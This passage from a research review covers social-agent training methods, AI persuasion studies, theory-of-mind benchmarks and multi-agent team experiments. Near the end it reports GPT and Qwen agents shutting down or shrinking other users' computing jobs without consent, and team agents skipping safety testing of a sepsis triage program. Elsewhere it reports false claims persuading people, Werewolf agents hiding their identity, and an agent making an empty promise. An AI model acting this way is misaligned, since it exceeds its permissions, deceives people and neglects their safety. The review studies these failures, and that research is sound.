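Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested whether making a user less informative helps training, as it should if unhelpful users make good training partners, and mostly found that it didn't. They kept one cooperative simulated user and gave each sentence of its replies a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced, before it reached the agent, by a note that it was inaudible. The user didn't know what had gone missing. This changes how much the agent hears without changing what the user knows or wants.

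They trained agents with GRPO on shop requests from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on travel and restaurant bookings from ToolWOZ. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the larger of the two agents, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Sentences lost in training | τ²-bench, none lost in test | τ²-bench, 40% lost in test | ToolWOZ, none lost in test | ToolWOZ, 40% lost in test |
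|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| None | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training agents on conversations with missing sentences did not improve their results on τ²-bench when sentences were missing, and it worsened their results when the conversation was complete. On ToolWOZ, the best of these agents gained 2.5 points, which is less than the difference of up to 6.1 points between three runs of one set-up. Training with a mix of clear and unclear users, or with a user who gradually became less clear, also produced no gain larger than this variation between runs.

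In ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask about missing words five times as often but hardly changed their success, so asking too little was not their only problem. Bao and colleagues also took 150 moments where an important detail seemed to have been lost and continued each conversation in different ways. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% on the cases that passed a later check. Asking every time something was inaudible recovered only 12%, so the agent needed to know which missing detail mattered.

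GRPO is badly suited to teaching this. It gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a well-chosen question and a pointless repeated search both count as good if the booking succeeds. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write down before each action what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. The algorithm then finds turns in different conversations where the agent was in the same situation, and adds a second term to the credit:

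A = (R − μ) / σ + (G − Ḡ) / σ

G is the eventual reward, discounted so that quicker success counts for more, and Ḡ is the average of G over the matching turns. A question now gets extra credit if conversations went better after it than after the other things the agent tried at that point.

With 40% of sentences missing in ToolWOZ, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with STAGPO completed 81.5% of tasks if it had trained on such conversations and 80.8% if it had trained only on clear ones. With GRPO, the figures were 74.8% and 74.6%. For this agent, the training method made far more difference than the clarity of the users it trained with. The smaller agent did benefit from unclear users once it was trained with STAGPO, completing 76.8% of tasks compared with 72.9% after training only with clear users. The results on τ²-bench were less consistent.

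These findings are compatible with those of Phan and colleagues, because masking information is different from simulating a difficult customer. Masking removes information at random, so the agent can learn little from it except to ask again. But an agent can learn to expect how a customer behaves when they haven't decided on a budget, or when they dislike a suggestion without saying why. Making a partner harder to understand therefore doesn't make it more realistic. Like Phan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues didn't test any agents with people.

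### Training for social goals

An assistant helping a customer or writer aims to give them what they want. In SOTOPIA, a text environment for two-person role-plays, each character instead has a background, a secret and a private goal, and the goals often conflict. For instance, one character may want to sell apples at $2.00 a pound while the other wants to pay $1.50. The characters can talk and perform actions such as smiling or hugging. A language model then rates each character on seven points, including whether they reached their goal, how the relationship changed and whether they kept their secret.

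A single score at the end of a conversation gives little information about which remarks helped. The main methods for training models in SOTOPIA differ mostly in how they deal with this problem.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, score each remark with hindsight. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and estimates how much each remark contributed, as a number α between 0 and 1. If G is the final score for the goal, a remark earns

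r = G · α

A remark that contributed two-thirds of a goal score of 9 gets a score of 6. GPT-4o scores the remark the same way for the relationship and for learning new information, and the remark's reward is the average of the three scores after rescaling. A reward model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that point, and the agent trains on the predictions, one remark at a time.

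Agents did much better when labels were based on the complete conversation, reaching a goal score of 7.81 out of 10 on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios. When GPT-4o gave the labels without knowing what came next, agents reached 6.69, slightly below an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. This difference makes sense because a friendly question may not help until several turns later.

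In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one model plays every character at once. After the conversation ends, each character receives a single reward that combines scores from a GPT-5 judge. The algorithm, a version of PPO, first passes this reward back from turn to turn and then divides each turn's share among its words. In conversations with an untrained model, the trained model scored higher than the SOTOPIA-RL agent, with its largest advantage in seeking compromises.

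Both sides of these conversations learn together, so language drift returned. Models repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages, and a bad turn could still earn credit if the conversation ended well. Jiang and colleagues began with imitation, had GPT-5 check every turn for natural language, and gave no credit to turns that failed the check. They also stopped training when the problems became severe. Training failed without these measures.

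Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on Werewolf, a game in which some players hide that they are werewolves and the others vote to eliminate suspects. The rules decide who wins, so the main reward needs no judge. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. They also report that surviving werewolves hid their identity more often than eliminated ones (59% versus 35%). This shows that hiding is correlated with survival, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to hide.

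*SocialRL* combines rewards during and after the conversation. For each remark, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria on each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. The share of criteria that the remark meets becomes its score rᵢ on that quality. The reward at turn t is

R = 0.3 · Σ wᵢ rᵢ

and the last turn also earns the score for the final outcome. The weights w change as the conversation develops, with more emphasis on rapport at the start and on the goal in the middle. Training raised the rate at which agents reached their goals by about 11 percentage points on SOTOPIA-π, a related set of role-plays. With the same rewards, PPO did 9.9 points better than GRPO against a GPT-5.5 partner. As in Bao and colleagues' study, it helped to judge a turn by what the agent could still achieve from that point.

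These partners respond and have hidden aims, which addresses much of the 2021 complaint about simple settings. But the protocol is still fixed. In *One Model, All Roles*, all the characters speak at once in every turn, so an agent can't learn when to stay silent.

### What model judges and partners can show

Language models produce nearly all the scores in SOTOPIA, so the value of the scores depends on how well these models agree with people. The original paper, *SOTOPIA* (2023), compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters on 200 conversations. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other (0.503 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), which limits how precisely any judge can be checked.

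Yu and colleagues had people rate three of their agents, including one from an earlier method, SOTOPIA-π. The table shows the average goal scores.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Trained on the goal reward alone | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, trained on all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-4o did but gave all of them much lower scores. Adding the rewards for relationships and information improved the score by 0.60 points when GPT-4o was the rater, but by only 0.09 when people were. GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, so the agent may partly have learned to do what GPT-4o scores highly.

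Yu and colleagues argue that the agent did not exploit its judge, because its advantage held with five different judges and five different partners. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) checked another method in a similar way and found the same ranking under three judges, although their scores differed. Such checks can rule out an exploit that works on only one model, but not a bias that language models share. Zhou and colleagues found such a bias in τ-bench, where simulated customers rated the agent more favourably than people did.

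*SocialRL* reports a correlation of 0.93 between its judge's ratings of goal achievement and human ratings in 100 conversations. This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish better conversations from worse ones. It is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate in absolute terms, since a judge that added two points to every human rating would still have a perfect correlation.

A judge can also reward something the character doesn't need. In one of *SocialRL*'s examples, Ethan wants Benjamin to take his turns in a board game more quickly. When the untrained agent plays Ethan, Benjamin suggests a one-minute limit, and Ethan scores 0 because the idea wasn't his. When the trained agent plays Ethan, it proposes a timer, they agree on ninety seconds, and Ethan scores 1. A person who just wanted a faster game might have preferred the first conversation. In an example from *One Model, All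 Roles*, an agent wins a disagreement about fried chicken by promising to visit a salad bar the next day. Jiang and colleagues count this as a social skill, but the episode ends that evening, so the agent never has to keep the promise.

The choice of partner can change an agent's score more than training does. *SocialRL*'s best agent reached its goal 50.2% of the time with a small Qwen model as its partner and 70.2% of the time with GPT-5.5. Training had improved the same agent by about seven points, averaged over four partners. A high score may therefore come from a skilful agent or an accommodating partner, so agents can be compared fairly only if they face the same partners. Even then, the scores show only which agent does best with those models. An agent that had improved by 20 points with a simulated user had a win rate of 50.6% when Suh and colleagues tested it with people.

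## How language models act among partners with private knowledge

Many scores for trained social agents come from language models judging conversations with other language models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models on people instead. Their experiments are strong evidence that a model trained mostly on text and two-person chat can do well at a social task, although the models may have succeeded without working out much about the people they talked to.

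### Changing people's minds

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

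The human persuaders included 87 people who had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were two models from OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20.

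| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers with fundraising experience raised it by 6.6 pence.

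The models had a large advantage in length and speed. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with unrestricted models contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the restricted ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

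A persuader can recite 37 facts without working out what the listener believes. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts, so understanding the other person may not help much in this task. Researchers could test this by comparing the other models with an AI that sent everybody the same facts. If it persuaded people equally well, the other models had gained little by adapting to their listeners.

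Even so, matching coached debaters at human speed is a considerable achievement, and participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. These results would be hard to reconcile with a claim that no system can converse well without early training in social games, but the critics of 2021 did not go that far. The setting was also narrow, since each model had one partner, took strict turns and was given its goal at the start. Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by people had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

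### An early test in the SocialAI rooms

The first language models tested in *The SocialAI school* had a much simpler task. A program described a room in text. The room contained two boxes, one with an apple inside, and a partner who named that box's colour. At each step the model wrote its next action, such as "turn left", and it had 15 steps to get the apple. It received no training on the task, only five worked episodes as examples and a record of its last three steps.

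The June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded in 15 of 20 test rooms (75%). None of the other five models beat the 50% expected from opening a box at random. Random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 was probably using what the partner said. The experimenters then replaced the examples. Some of the new ones showed a partner naming the colour of other objects, such as doors and levers, and others showed a single box with nobody else present. GPT-4 now had to combine the two kinds of example, and its success rate fell to 55%.

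This resembles the failure of the reinforcement learning agents that followed a pointing partner to boxes and levers but not to doors. It is weaker evidence, because 55% of 20 rooms is 11, only four fewer than before, and a difference that small could be luck. *The SocialAI school* presents the test as a demonstration of the software and calls for more detailed experiments. It also describes the model's performance as impressive, because the model did this well from five examples, while the paper's own agents had needed long training.

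### Knowing what a partner knows, and using it

*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference between literal theory of mind (reporting beliefs) and functional theory of mind (acting on them) a "knowing-doing gap". In its example, a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they play repeatedly, they can alternate between the two concerts. GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but didn't follow it when it played.

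Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, built 300 household tasks that measure both abilities at once. Two or more agents, usually three, share a simulated 3D home. Each has private facts, cannot enter some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. To describe who knows what, the researchers write

K_a(φ)

for "agent a knows the fact φ". This is true if a has seen φ or heard it from another agent. Knowledge can be nested:

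K_a(K_b(φ))

means that a knows that b knows φ. If φ is "the bowl is on the table", an agent that puts the bowl there in an empty room makes φ true, but K_b(φ) stays false until b looks or somebody tells b. Then a still needs some sign that b has seen the bowl or received the message before K_a(K_b(φ)) is true.

In one task, a picture frame has to go on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows this but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is on a stool in a closet it can't enter. Agent 2 knows neither fact but can enter both rooms. If φ is "the frame belongs on cabinet 43", then K₀(φ) is true at the start and K₁(φ) and K₂(φ) are false. Agent 0 should notice that the others don't know φ and tell agent 2 immediately.

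Agent 0 spent the first turns on other jobs and sent no messages. On turn 5, agent 1 told agent 2 where to find the frame and guessed that it belonged on cabinet 40. Agent 2 put it there on turn 10. On turn 16, agent 0 asked agent 2 to move it to cabinet 43, but the episode was about to end. Agent 0 knew from the start where the frame belonged, and one early message could have solved this part of the task.

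An AI coding agent wrote the tasks, and Juneja and colleagues checked each one in two ways. A planning program looked for a sequence of actions and messages that would complete the task. Agents then attempted the task with every private fact revealed to everyone, and the researchers rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this second check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible.

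The functional score counts a task as solved when every object is in the right place and state. The literal score comes from questions asked at the end, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Each model tried each task three times, and the table shows its average success rate and how often it solved a task all three times.

| Model | Standard: acted successfully | Standard: all three times | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: acted successfully | Hard: all three times | Hard: answered correctly |
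|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 0 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 0 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 0 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 0 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 | 36.7 |

On the hard tasks, the models answered an average of 45% of the questions correctly but acted successfully only about 5% of the time. No model solved any task on all three attempts, but this adds little to the averages, because a model with a 5% chance on every task would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000 (0.05³).

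On the standard tasks, however, both kinds of score average about 19%, and Gemini-Flash acted successfully more often than it answered correctly. Models therefore aren't always better at answering than at acting. The large gap appears only on the hard tasks, where success at acting fell and correct answers more than doubled.

How Juneja and colleagues made the tasks helps explain this. Their coding agent worked from examples of earlier tasks, and for the hard set, 90% of these were tasks that a group of models including GPT-5.4 had failed to carry out, compared with 80% for the standard set. This pushed the agent towards tasks that models fail to carry out, whether or not they can answer questions about them. The method is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often models have this problem in ordinary situations.

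The results also seem to cover fewer tasks than the 150 in each set. A score of 22.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 150, and all the three-run scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 tasks per set. Some runs are missing for Kimi, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, and the researchers counted these as failures.

The individual failures may be more informative than the scores. Juneja and colleagues read 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In eight, an agent did its job but never told the partner who needed to know. In four, agents wasted messages on low-priority facts or on partners they couldn't reach. One agent asked its partner twice to put a bowl in a kitchen the partner couldn't enter. In tasks where agents also had private aims, one told everybody it would close a fridge the group needed open and then closed it, evidently without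 considering what the others would do with this information.

### Gaze and movement

People also learn what others know by watching where they look and walk. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can send and read such signals. Two agents stand in a simulated room with two similar boxes, one of which contains money. The first agent knows which one and has to either help or mislead the second. For ten rounds, they take turns moving, rotating and changing their facial expressions, and they also talk in every third round. At the end, the box closer to the second agent opens.

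Yan and colleagues also varied whether the first agent was instructed to consider what its partner would infer. A competitive agent that ignores its partner's inferences should walk straight to the money and reveal its location, while one that considers them should lead the partner to the empty box. The instruction made no reliable difference in the 11 vision-language models they tested, which take images as well as text.

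Most of the models didn't send a clear signal, because their gaze and movement didn't point consistently to either box. InternVL-14B did better when cooperating, since it looked at the right box and moved towards it, but its partner's choices were almost unrelated to these signals. MiniCPM-8B changed its expression in most rounds, but this conveyed little about where the money was. A smaller InternVL model sent clearer signals when the images were replaced with blank ones.

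PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-designed module for tracking beliefs, succeeded in all the conditions, so the task is possible. Yan and colleagues then trained two InternVL models to copy PCM-LLM's actions. This made both models worse at cooperating, although the smaller one got better at misleading its partner. The researchers suspect that copying single actions doesn't teach an agent how the actions in a whole exchange fit together. They suggest reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that depends on which box the partner finally chooses. This would resemble the LIGHT experiments in which an agent earned a point for getting its partner to do something.

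These findings provide little evidence about the strongest models, because Yan and colleagues tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters. They also had no human participants, so nobody knows how well people would read an animated character's gaze in this room.

### Predicting what a group will do

Someone who understands each member of a group may still misjudge the group. In the Abilene paradox, for example, everyone privately dislikes a plan but agrees to it because they think the others want it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios like this for *GroupToM-Bench*, with dialogue, a picture of the scene and information about what each character privately wants. They asked 11 models about the individuals first and then about the group.

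| What the question is about | People (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one person believes | 91.7 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| What one person will do | 88.4 | 72.3 | 73.9 | 69.6 |
| Hidden tension in the group | 89.4 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 37.3 |
| What the group will end up doing | 89.2 | 45.0 | 48.3 | 34.3 |

Each multiple-choice question has four options, one or more of which may be right. That gives 15 possible answers, so random guessing would score about 7%. The models did far better, but they scored more than 20 points lower on questions about groups than on questions about individuals, while people scored almost the same on both.

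Tang and colleagues examined 100 wrong predictions about group outcomes from GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B. The most common mistake, which accounted for 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen's, was to predict that the group would reach a sensible agreement. They conclude that models add up what individuals want and overlook pressure to conform. They also mention that safety training may make models reluctant to predict bad outcomes. But they built the scenarios so that adding up individual wishes gives the wrong answer, and a model that expected every group to go wrong might therefore do well without understanding why. Scenarios in which the group decides well despite the pressure would help show whether a model understands the pressure or just expects bad outcomes.

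This tests literal theory of mind, because the model reads about a group and never joins it. A model that acts in a group has a different problem, because the other members affect what it does.

### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one job, the program decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It should catch 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, the program has to treat at least 27, so even without any unnecessary treatment the average cost is

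(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents can't meet both goals and have to decide which matters more. A project manager in the team splits the job into eight parts and gives each to a different agent.

Teams usually made choices that were less safe than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and at most 5 points with the two weaker models. On another job, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so more capable models weren't consistently better or worse in teams.

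Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found it missed sick patients. After the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

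Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Psychologists have long observed diffusion of responsibility in people, who have plenty of social experience, so seeing it in a model isn't clear evidence that the model lacks such experience. An agent that keeps to its own part of a job may also just be following instructions, as its developers usually want.

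In these teams, every agent worked for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used newer models and gave each agent a different user to serve. In one setting, a clinic is fully booked and urgent patients call during the morning. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient's appointment and rebook that patient. The researchers compared a team, in which each caller has their own agent, with a coordinator, which takes every call itself. In half of the scenarios, the facts that show a case is urgent arrive over several calls, some possibly from a relative. The table shows how often, in these harder scenarios, each arrangement both booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the routine patient.

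| Model | Team (%) | Coordinator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 67.9 | 76.3 |

When Opus 5's teams failed a patient, the agent dealing with the case had every relevant fact 57% of the time, and at least one agent had them all 80% of the time. This looks like the gap between knowing and acting in *EnactToM*, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. Opus 5's agents often booked the patient for a later day because they were unwilling to move a routine appointment.

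Messaging didn't always help either. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 succeeded 81.0% of the time when its agents had only the shared patient notes, compared with 69.5% when they could message each other.

In another setting, agents acting for researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, which Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had better overall results, so a score for the whole group can hide behaviour that its members would resent.

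Neither study shows that training on two-person chat causes these problems, because each compared a team and a single agent running on the same models, and neither varied how those models were trained. Part of the gap must also come from splitting up the information, since the coordinator sees every request while a team has to pass messages. A human team would face the same difficulty, so a comparison with human teams would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

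The remedies suggest that the models already had much of the ability they needed. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions and no further training, the success rate of Opus 5's teams across all the scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5's rose from 65.3% to 91.8%. But the researchers had to work out what was going wrong in this clinic and write rules to correct it, and different rules helped in other settings. A socially competent newcomer would be expected to work out some of these rules alone, as Bruner's boy worked out the rules of the picture-book game.

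### Speaking and acting at once

In all these experiments, agents exchange written messages or take turns speaking, but people who carry a sofa together talk while they move, interrupt each other and say "mm-hm" to show that they are listening. In *EMIP*, Terao, Sagara and colleagues (2026) built a platform for studying this in the video game *Minecraft*. Several people and several AI agents can share one world, and they can talk, listen and act at the same time. They can also carry an object together, and then each one's movements affect the others.

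This goes further than SIMA 2, where one user talks to one helper. An agent in *EMIP* may have to decide whether to interrupt, whom a remark is for, and whether to keep walking while it answers. The platform also records what each agent observed and when. If an agent walks past a partner who needs help, researchers can check whether it saw the partner and didn't help, or never saw the partner. Terao and colleagues leave the choice of model and task to the researchers who use the platform.
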